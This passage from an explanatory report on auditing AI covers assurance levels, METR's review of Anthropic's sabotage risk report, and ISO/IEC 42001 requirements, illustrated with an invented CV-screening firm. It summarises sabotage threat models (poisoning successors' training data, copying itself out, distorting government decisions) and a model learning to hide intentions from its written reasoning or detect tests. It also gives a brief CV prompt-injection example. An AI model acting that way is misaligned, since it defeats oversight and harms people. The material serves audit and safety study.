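Even a valid result describes only the version tested, so Brundage and colleagues suggest more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor the live system's behaviour automatically. An audit's findings would lapse once any assumption behind them was no longer true. At the end of 2025, third-party assessments were still one-off, and companies often updated their systems without giving assessors access to the new version.

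### Attempts to standardise testing

Common standards could make test results easier to compare by getting testers to plan and document their work in similar ways. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, is developing the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Part 2, a technical specification, applies the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems, and other parts cover topics such as red-teaming. Such standards are less suited to setting pass marks, because an acceptable error rate for a film recommender would be too high for a tumour detector.

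Other projects focus on what testers and developers disclose. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, contributed staff time to two of them, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM lists the information that companies should publish to show that their evaluations were rigorous, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A reader could use them to spot a poor evaluation, but a model could still perform very badly in an evaluation that followed both.

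The AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer works like a long questionnaire about one AI application. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, assessors gather test results and documents to argue that the system meets the criteria.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the catalogue to an art installation. Visitors stand in front of a webcam while a film plays, and the plot changes with the emotions that software reads in their faces. The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers rebuilt its model and assessed the copy. Their first attempt failed because the data contained too little information on race, age and other characteristics to test for fairness. They found better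 data, improved the model and repeated the questionnaire. Technical tests along the way revealed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation. The improved version met the criteria.

The exercise suggests that a catalogue can help developers find and fix faults. It is weaker evidence about the finished system, because the developers were assessing their own work. They ran out of time and covered only reliability and fairness, although their risk analysis had flagged other dimensions as equally risky. A visitor who saw only the word "certified" would not know that nobody had assessed data protection, even though the system films people's faces.

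### Four abstraction errors

That visitor would be generalising from part of a system to the whole. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when a correct finding about the part an auditor examined leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen at a frontier developer, though smaller companies can make the same mistakes.

*Portfolio blindness* comes from auditing only the most visible system. A developer may have a public chatbot with careful safeguards and an internal version of the same model with wider permissions and fewer filters. If the auditor tests only the chatbot, she misses the riskier system. Pinfold might show her its standard tool while its largest customer uses a special version that favours graduates of certain universities.

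*Configuration drift* occurs when the set-up in use no longer matches the one tested, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, if Pinfold let its tool search the web for each applicant, the tool would start to retrieve information about religion or illness that never appeared in a CV. The auditor's results would then apply only to the earlier set-up.

Parts that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system. For example, Pinfold might connect its CV reader to an email program so that the tool can invite applicants to interviews. Each works well alone, but together they let an applicant hide an instruction in her CV that makes the tool email her the other candidates' details. Conversely, strong controls can make a system fairly low-risk even if its model has worrying tendencies.

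The remaining error is a *mismatch of security boundaries*. A developer might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but store its model weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

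They infer that auditors should treat the company as a whole as the most important level of analysis. That follows for anyone worried about what a frontier developer might do to the wider world. An employer who wants to buy one tool has a narrower question, and a favourable conclusion about the whole company could also mislead her, because a careful company can sell a bad product. The list does not name this error of judging the part by the whole.

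### The AI Assurance Levels

Auditors with little time cannot rule out every abstraction error, and a report should make clear which ones remain possible. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to do this. The readiness column gives Brundage and colleagues' forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some safeguards switched off, limited internal information, the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red-teaming, review of documents, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
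| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, staff across several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the one in use, comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal safety communications, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
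| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, access to facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 she accepts most of its statements without checking them. She might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She could notice an obvious mismatch between a policy and the documents, but probably not that staff ignore the policy. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself, and could discover that the company published only its best test results. She still assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

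AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and an auditor at this level could no longer take payment from the company. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined attempts to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms-control treaties and have in mind agreements between the United States and China. They put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, around $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels, all "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

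### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of whether its models might sabotage people's work. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions" that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, copying itself out of the company, or distorting decisions inside a major government.

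Much of the argument depended on three claims about Claude Opus 4, the main model in question: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an independent check on that argument. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits, and three of Brundage's co-authors work at METR. Anthropic's claims served as the criteria, in the sense used in the previous section.

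METR began its official review on 20 August and published it ten weeks later. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests of the model, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another assessor, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. It also used its own measurements of how long a software task the Claude models could complete, although it had not made them for this review.

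METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous capabilities. Another concerned the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down, which would falsely reassure a tester who reads its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

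METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 3 and 9 because Anthropic had dealt with many of the criticisms. METR still thought the model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing anything down. It suspected that Opus 4 could tell when it was in a test more easily than Anthropic allowed for, which would weaken the alignment tests. It also criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR did not think any of these points changed the conclusion, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities.

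METR's checks had several limits. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. It saw evidence on how accurately Anthropic's automated monitors detected bad behaviour, but did not test the monitors because its own examples of bad behaviour were too unlike what the monitors were designed to detect. To test the checklist answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account matched the company's, but one interview is weak evidence about an entire organisation. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, so readers have to rely on METR's account of them.

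A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing, and METR considered the redactions in Anthropic's own report small and justified.

The label AAL-1 fits the review's length and its reliance on the company's statements, but not its methods. The level calls for private tests and red-teaming, whereas METR mostly examined an argument and the evidence for it. METR also went through internal documents in more depth than AAL-1 requires. A reader who saw only "AAL-1" might assume that METR had spent ten weeks red-teaming the model.

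### Whether any audit has reached AAL-2

AAL-2 was forecast for early to mid-2026. No assessor appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2 by early December, which leaves open whether any published work meets the description without using the label.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR had some non-public material but mainly critiqued a report. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a "no". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based only on the company's internal report and described as relatively lightweight.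 Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication.

Access then improved, and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and is the nearest candidate for AAL-2. The team saw extensive non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's ability to publish this disagreement shows that it has some independence.

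The work still seems to fall short of AAL-2 in other respects. AAL-2 requires at least months of work and a broad look at company practices, whereas this assessment concerned one kind of risk and appeared soon after the new access began. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could tell readers that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Redaction reduces an audit's benefit to the public, though it does not make the audit less thorough.

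Other companies are moving in the same direction. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. AVERI, the think tank behind much of the work on AALs, also planned audit pilots, according to *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage).

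Deeper access may make auditors less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards fear that auditors given a desk and a badge will come to see the staff as friends and find it harder to criticise them. To reduce this risk, AAL-2 requires waiting periods before people move between auditor and company, limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client, and published terms of engagement. An audit with all the access AAL-2 requires would therefore still not qualify as AAL-2 without these safeguards.

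### Why neither examination replaces the other

METR's discovery about the chain of thought is a good reason to examine an organisation even when its models have been tested thoroughly. A tester with only the finished model could have read thousands of pages of innocent reasoning without being able to tell whether the model was innocent or had learned to appear so. The answer depended on how Anthropic had trained the model, and METR got closer to it by asking the company.

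Tests also cover only the systems that a company gives the testers. They cannot show that the company is running a riskier model in-house, that an executive can overrule the safety team, or that the company ran an evaluation five times and published only the best result. They do not show whether anyone will repeat the tests before the next release.

Examining the organisation without testing the system would be just as wrong. Pinfold could follow its procedures perfectly and still sell a tool that marks down women, because the procedures called for an accuracy test and nobody had thought to test for a gap between men and women. An auditor who read the records would find that the staff did what they were supposed to do. Autischer and colleagues found faults in their emotion recogniser only when they ran it. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where they blame the Boeing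 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators' excessive deference to the manufacturer's own certification.

An examiner who relies on a company's documents also repeats any measurement errors in them. METR caught the miscounted survey response because it checked how Anthropic had produced the number. A reviewer who checked only that Anthropic had run a survey and that a manager had approved it would have missed the error.

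A good organisational audit could make separate tests unnecessary only if the auditor could recognise poor testing. The surest way to do so is to repeat some of the tests, which is technical evaluation, and few people can do both jobs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that audits of frontier AI need technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, as well as assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in assurance professionals being considered necessary, but METR's experience supports her. METR had the technical skill to question Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4, and its weakest evidence came from the single staff interview.

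Testing systems and examining organisations are most useful when the findings from each guide the other. An auditor at Pinfold could check the company's list of live versions against customers' invoices to see whether any are missing, then run the name test on a version chosen at random. If her result differs from the figure in Pinfold's files, she knows which records to examine next.

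## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks Pinfold against the standard's numbered clauses and a list of controls that Pinfold draws up itself. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and the first edition is still current. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The European edition dates from March 2026, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

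Any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them can apply the standard, whatever its size, so an employer that buys Pinfold's tool could apply it too.

### The shared structure

ISO's management-system standards share a template, the *harmonised structure*, which gives them the same clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, and much of the same text. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Clause 9.2, for example, covers internal audits in ISO 9001 (quality), ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and ISO/IEC 42001.

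A company that already follows one of these standards can extend its audits and management meetings to AI instead of starting new ones. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, companies that follow neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 27001 may need more time because they may lack regular reviews and formal risk management. Because of the template, much of ISO/IEC 42001 is not about AI. The rules on document control would also suit a company that doesn't use AI, and clause 4.1 requires Pinfold to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

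ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), its public summary of the standard, describes the method as Plan-Do-Check-Act. Roughly, an organisation plans under clauses 4 to 7, carries out the plan under clause 8, checks the results under clause 9, acts on them under clause 10, and then repeats the cycle. It can start anywhere and does not have to follow the clauses in numerical order.

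### Clauses 4 to 10

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it must have on record |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify relevant issues, its role in relation to each AI system, interested parties and their requirements, and the boundaries of the management system | The scope, and a description of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities | The AI policy |
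| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people and societies, set AI objectives | The risk processes, the Statement of Applicability, impact assessments, the objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, make sure staff are competent and know the policy, plan communication, control documents | Evidence of competence |
| 8. Operation | Run the planned processes and controls, repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise, control what suppliers provide | Results of every risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, and enough evidence that processes ran as planned |
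| 9. Performance evaluation | Decide what to measure, how and when; conduct internal audits; hold management reviews | Measurements, the audit programme and its results, results of the reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Keep improving the system, correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | Each nonconformity, the action taken and its result |

Pinfold has two roles under clause 4, as a customer of the language model's developer and as a provider to employers. It also chooses how much of its own business the management system covers. The scope can be as small as one department, according to the AIQI Consortium.

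Clause 5 requires the AI policy to include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to improve the management system. The standard does not prescribe the policy's position on fairness or any other value. The objectives that follow from the policy must be measurable "if practicable".

Clause 9 requires the organisation to evaluate the management system's performance. The standard defines "performance" to include the results of using AI systems as well as the results of managing them. Top management must then review trends in nonconformities, measurements and audit results, so it should eventually learn if an AI system's accuracy is falling.

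### From a risk to the Statement of Applicability

Most of the AI-specific work in the clauses is in clause 6. Pinfold starts by setting *risk criteria*, its own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies its risks and estimates their consequences for the company, individuals and societies. Where it can, it estimates how likely they are. It gives each risk a level, compares the level with the criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

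To treat a risk, Pinfold might change the tool, drop a feature or limit how customers may use it. It has to determine every *control* it needs, meaning any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a test or a software filter. It then compares its controls with Annex A, a reference list at the back of the standard, to check that it has not missed a necessary one. Pinfold can also add controls of its own.

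The outcome is the *Statement of Applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or leaving out controls. A company that only uses bought-in AI might leave out most of the development controls because it develops no AI, but Pinfold would struggle to justify doing so. The organization also writes a treatment plan, and designated managers must approve it and accept the remaining risk.

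The *AI system impact assessment* comes last in clause 6.1, but Pinfold should do it early because Pinfold has to consider the results in its risk assessment. In the risk assessment, Pinfold identifies anything that could help or hinder its AI objectives. The impact assessment starts with the people the tool could affect, and covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Pinfold must document the result of the impact assessment but can choose whether to share it.

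The clause gives little detail on how to carry out this assessment. In May 2025, SC 42 published guidance on it as ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It covers when to assess, who is responsible, who approves the result and how to keep it up to date. The written assessment should describe the system, its data and models, the place of use, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures taken in response. The standard also includes an example template and a section on setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. ISO/IEC 42005 contains only guidance, so Pinfold may use another method.

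### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings. It states ten control objectives, because the heading on the AI system life cycle has two. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts only nine.

| Heading | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way to report concerns |
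| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | The assessment process, its records, effects on individuals and on society |
| A.6.1 Development objectives and processes | 2 | Aims and procedures for responsible development |
| A.6.2 Life-cycle stages | 7 | Requirements, design, verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, technical documents, event logs |
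| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User information, reports of harm, incidents, reporting duties |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Processes, objectives, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to "document" something, often after defining or assessing it. The controls use "shall", and Pinfold must implement those it has determined are necessary. Annex B explains how to implement each control, mostly using "should" and "can". Pinfold can adapt that advice without having to justify its departures from it in the Statement of Applicability.

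### One risk at Pinfold

Suppose Pinfold's data scientist examines 4,000 applications to one customer and estimates the applicants' ages from their graduation years. The tool selected 28% of the 3,000 applicants under 50 and 20% of the 1,000 who were 50 or older. The margin of error for this eight-point gap is about three points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The older group's selection rate is 0.71 times the younger group's (20/28). Under its risk criteria, Pinfold treats any ratio below 0.8 as unacceptable, a threshold it borrowed from the four-fifths rule.

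The impact assessment should already include this possibility. Under Annex B, an organisation should take into account the protection needs of groups including elderly persons and workers, and consider effects on people's "life opportunities". Pinfold's assessment records that older applicants may lose interviews, and that employers may misuse the tool by rejecting everyone below a certain score.

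The risk then goes into Pinfold's risk register. The standard does not prescribe a format, but a useful entry would look something like this:

- **Risk:** the tool gives lower scores to equally qualified applicants aged 50 or over.
- **Suspected cause:** the language model treats older qualifications and long careers as signs of a weaker applicant.
- **Consequences:** lost interviews for applicants, legal claims and lost customers for Pinfold, fewer jobs for older people.
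- **Likelihood and level:** already happening at one customer, high.
- **Decision:** treat before the next release. The head of product is responsible.

Pinfold decides to hide graduation years from the model and to introduce or tighten nine controls. The table shows what each involves and what evidence an auditor could ask to see.

| Control | What Pinfold does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impacts on individuals | Reassesses the effects on older applicants with an employment lawyer | The assessment and the lawyer's comments |
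| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Tests each version on matched CVs that suggest different ages, and requires a ratio of at least 0.8 | Test plan, test CVs, results by version |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Releases a version only after the head of product has seen the result | Signed approvals |
| A.6.2.6 Monitoring | Calculates the ratio each month from live scores | Monthly reports |
| A.7.4 Data quality | Requires enough older applicants in the CVs it uses for development and testing | The requirement, checks on each data set |
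| A.8.2 User information | Warns employers against automatic rejection | The current user guide |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Gives applicants a way to report unfair treatment | Reports and replies |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Requires the model's developer to announce changes in advance | The contract, notices of changes |
| Pinfold's own control | Has a recruiter reread 50 low-scoring CVs from older applicants each month | The recruiter's notes |

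All nine go into the Statement of Applicability, with the reason for each. The next version scores 0.83 on the matched CVs. Pinfold must still verify that the treatment works in use, because employers' real applicants may differ from the test CVs. A manager must also accept the remaining risk.

### What a nonconformity would look like

Suppose the developer updates its language model in March, and Pinfold's engineers release a new version without running the age test. When an auditor asks for the live version's result, Pinfold has none to show. That is a nonconformity, because Pinfold has not implemented a control that it listed as necessary. It would still be a nonconformity even if a later test gave a ratio of 0.9.

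Clause 10.2 requires Pinfold to run the test, deal with any harm, and find out why nobody ran it earlier. Perhaps the release checklist covered changes to Pinfold's code but not to the supplier's model. Pinfold then looks for similar gaps, such as a security test with the same flaw, corrects the checklist, and later reviews whether the correction worked.

Suppose instead that the engineers run every test, but the monthly report shows that the live ratio has fallen to 0.74. Pinfold investigates within a week, returns to the previous version and records what it did. It has missed its own target, and some older applicants have probably lost interviews. Yet an auditor may find nothing wrong with the management system, because Pinfold used it to detect and correct the fault.

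### Where the standard touches technical testing

The standard refers to testing in many places. It uses "verification and validation" in the software-engineering sense of checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use.

| Place | What the organisation must do | What the guidance adds on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 8.1 and 8.3 | Monitor whether controls work, and verify that risk treatment is effective | No test methods |
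| Clause 9.1 | Choose what to measure, the methods and the timing, and keep the results | No test methods |
| A.6.1.3 Development processes | Define and document them | Testing requirements, means of testing, release criteria |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define and document the measures and the criteria for using them | Test methods, representative test data, acceptable error rates |
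| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Ensure that appropriate requirements are met first | Tests to pass, metrics to meet, user testing, approvals |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define what ongoing operation needs, including performance monitoring | Error rates, changes in live data, acceptable values for each metric |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Detecting performance outside the intended conditions |
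| A.7.2 to A.7.6 Data | Manage data, set quality requirements and ensure that data meet them | Accuracy, representativeness, effects of bias on performance and fairness |

Several other controls relate indirectly to testing. The guidance on resources (A.4) suggests recording known biases in data and the evaluation methods used, and the guidance on design (A.6.2.3) covers how developers evaluate and refine models. Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) can include test records and error rates, and information for users (A.8.2) can include accuracy. Organisations that use AI can monitor the accuracy of its outputs (A.9.3), and those that buy it should require a supplier to take corrective action if its system does not perform as intended (A.10.3).

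The binding requirements are mostly about defining and documenting. Control A.6.2.4 requires Pinfold to define its verification and validation measures, but Annex B uses "should" for evaluating the system against the documented criteria. Pinfold must still do more than write a test plan, because clause 8.1 requires it to implement its controls and A.6.2.5 requires it to meet appropriate requirements before deployment. But it has wide discretion over what to test and how thoroughly. The University of Edinburgh lecture *Implementation of 42001* makes the same point about the life-cycle controls, which put requirements on the process "but leave many details undefined".

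NIST mapped its AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For the framework's recommendation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, the mapping lists only the two controls on assessing impacts on individuals and on society. A company could satisfy those with a careful written analysis and no statistical test. The guidance on data quality says organisations should consider the effect of bias on fairness and adjust the data and model until they are "acceptable for the use case", but the organisation decides what is acceptable.

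### Whether it sets a pass mark

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy, maximum error rate or limit on gaps between groups. The closest it comes to setting a minimum is a list of activities, such as monitoring a system's performance and keeping logs while it is in use.

Annex B even works through the choice of a metric without giving a value. An organisation might choose the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error:

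F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of suitable applicants the tool selects, FP the number of unsuitable applicants it selects, and FN the number of suitable applicants it misses. If Pinfold's tool selects 80 of 100 suitable applicants and 40 unsuitable ones, its F1 score is 160/220, or 0.73. The organisation "can then establish an F1 value" for the system to meet. Nothing in the standard indicates whether 0.73 is good enough. The score would also be the same if all 20 of the suitable applicants whom the tool missed were over 50, so Pinfold could choose a respectable metric that tells it nothing about its age problem.

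The guidance suggests basing acceptable values on expert advice and on what interested parties expect relative to existing non-AI practice. This is sensible unless the existing practice is biased.

Other standards supply some of the missing methods. ISO's catalogue for SC 42 includes separate documents on classification performance, robustness, unwanted bias and data quality. Guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 is at an early stage. However, the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a company retrains a model or changes the underlying technology, as Pinfold does whenever its supplier updates the language model.

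### The argument over setting your own bar

It makes sense for the standard to leave the numbers out, because no single error rate would suit every sector that could use it. Annex D's examples include health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that checks a language model's answers against reference documents. In their clinical example, the documents support three of an answer's four claims, giving a score of 0.75. This is below the chosen threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a person for review. They stress that such a threshold is "not a universal constant", because it trades false alarms against missed errors, and how serious each is depends on the setting.

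A performance threshold set in 2023 would also be out of date, because it would reflect that year's models and tests. The duty to choose suitable measures and review the results still applies to newer systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that continuous risk management suits AI agents better than a focus on performance metrics, because agents' failures often emerge only after release, as the agents interact with other systems and people.

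In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue more broadly for "management-based regulation", which gives companies flexibility in how they manage risks, over prescriptive rules. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed guardrails to work, and that a flexible leash is more realistic. They are writing about government regulation, but their reasoning also applies to standards, as does their warning that a leash protects other people only while someone holds it firmly. A regulator can investigate and punish companies, while a voluntary standard depends on customers and certification bodies for enforcement.

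A lenient company can look better than a strict one. If a competitor of Pinfold's requires a ratio of only 0.6 between age groups, its tool passes with a score of 0.65. Pinfold requires 0.8 and its tool scores 0.78, so Pinfold has to record a failure and deal with it, even though its tool treats older applicants better.

The competitor is not entirely free to choose its limit. Its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, and age-discrimination law applies to employers and perhaps to the company itself. Customers may demand a stricter limit in their contracts. An auditor could object if the limit contradicted the company's own impact assessment. But if neither the law nor a contract sets a limit, the standard gives the auditor no basis for preferring 0.8 to 0.6. According to Dhiman, the substantive definition of unacceptable or high risk has to come from context, contract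 or law.

A company can do what a clause requires but do it weakly. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) illustrate this in *CEDAR-42001* with an invented company that has a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions, answered them for the company, and scored each practice on how well the company could trace, operate, monitor, improve and coordinate it. The company met the requirement in 89.9% of cases, but only 34.3% of those reached the researchers' "high assurance" category. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of high assurance. Because the researchers invented the company and designed the scale, the figures don't measure how common the problem is.

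The laboratories that tested DNA software under ASB 018 could comply with it almost regardless of what their tests found. ISO/IEC 42001 is better in one respect, because a company that writes down a limit of 0.8 can fail it. But it has some of the same weakness, because a company can choose an easier limit or a vaguer objective to avoid failing.

Disclosure would be a better remedy than a universal pass mark, which would work poorly for the reasons Chaturvedi and colleagues give. Pinfold has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and can keep its impact assessment private. For now, an employer comparing the two tools has to ask for the limits, and may never learn that one company's is 0.8 and the other's is 0.6. ISO and IEC could require companies to disclose their limits and the reasons for them, without setting the values or making companies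 reveal their test CVs.

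## How an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is awarded

Suppose Pinfold wants a certificate for the management system built around its CV-screening tool. An accredited certification body has to follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* contains much of the wording of both. It is a checklist, dated April 2026, that certification bodies fill in when they apply to India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB).

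Certification normally runs in three-year cycles. The first cycle begins with a two-stage audit, followed by surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third.

### Application, scope and access

In its application, Pinfold must describe the scope of certification it wants, its sites, staff and processes, and any outsourced work that affects conformity. It must also name any consultant who helped with the management system. The certification body checks that it is competent to do the audit. If it rejects the application, it must tell Pinfold why.

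A company can apply for certification of a single department, but ISO/IEC 42006 limits what it can leave out. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the Statement of Applicability reflects them. If the system depends on something outside the scope, the company must still include that dependency in its risk assessment. The certification body will not audit the developer of Pinfold's language model, but Pinfold must have considered what happens when the developer changes the model. Pinfold could probably leave out a second, unrelated AI product, as long as the certificate did not suggest that it was included.

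According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company that is not yet fully operational may be able to get a certificate if it can show that its policies and procedures are in place. Its auditors would have few records to examine.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask Pinfold whether any information is too confidential to show, such as source code or raw data. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until Pinfold arranges access. So a certification body can certify a company without reading its code. This is reasonable if the auditor is checking whether managers approved each release, but less so if the only evidence that a control works is in the withheld data.

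### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years' full-time work experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covered AI management system audits
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten audit days or three full audits in the past five years

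Every auditor must also know the basic concepts of AI and the client's business sector. Other knowledge, such as how to implement all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, can be spread across the team. If there are signs of an incident that seriously harmed people, the team as a whole must be able to trace them to the part of the management system responsible.

One year of work related to AI is a modest requirement. An auditor with that experience should be able to follow Pinfold's test plan and ask why nobody tested a release, but may not know enough to notice that the test CVs are unrealistic. A certification body can add a technical expert, who advises the team and works alongside an auditor but cannot act as one.

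*Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), from Italy's accreditation body Accredia, suggests that these criteria need some interpretation. It adds guidance based on what Accredia had observed while accrediting certification bodies. Accredia wants auditors' experience to be current and continuous, and to cover modern AI methods and risks, such as machine learning and bias in training data. It does not accept a course certificate alone as proof of competence. The certification body must show that the syllabus was adequate and that the training worked, for instance through a test or simulated audit.

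Team leaders must have taken part in at least three complete management-system audits under an experienced ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Because few such auditors existed when the standard came out, ISO/IEC 27001 information security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. Under *JIS Q42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft translation, the two years start in the year after publication, which would extend the exception to the end of 2027. Until then, someone may lead an audit of Pinfold without having taken part in three audits of AI management systems.

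### Conflicts of interest and liability

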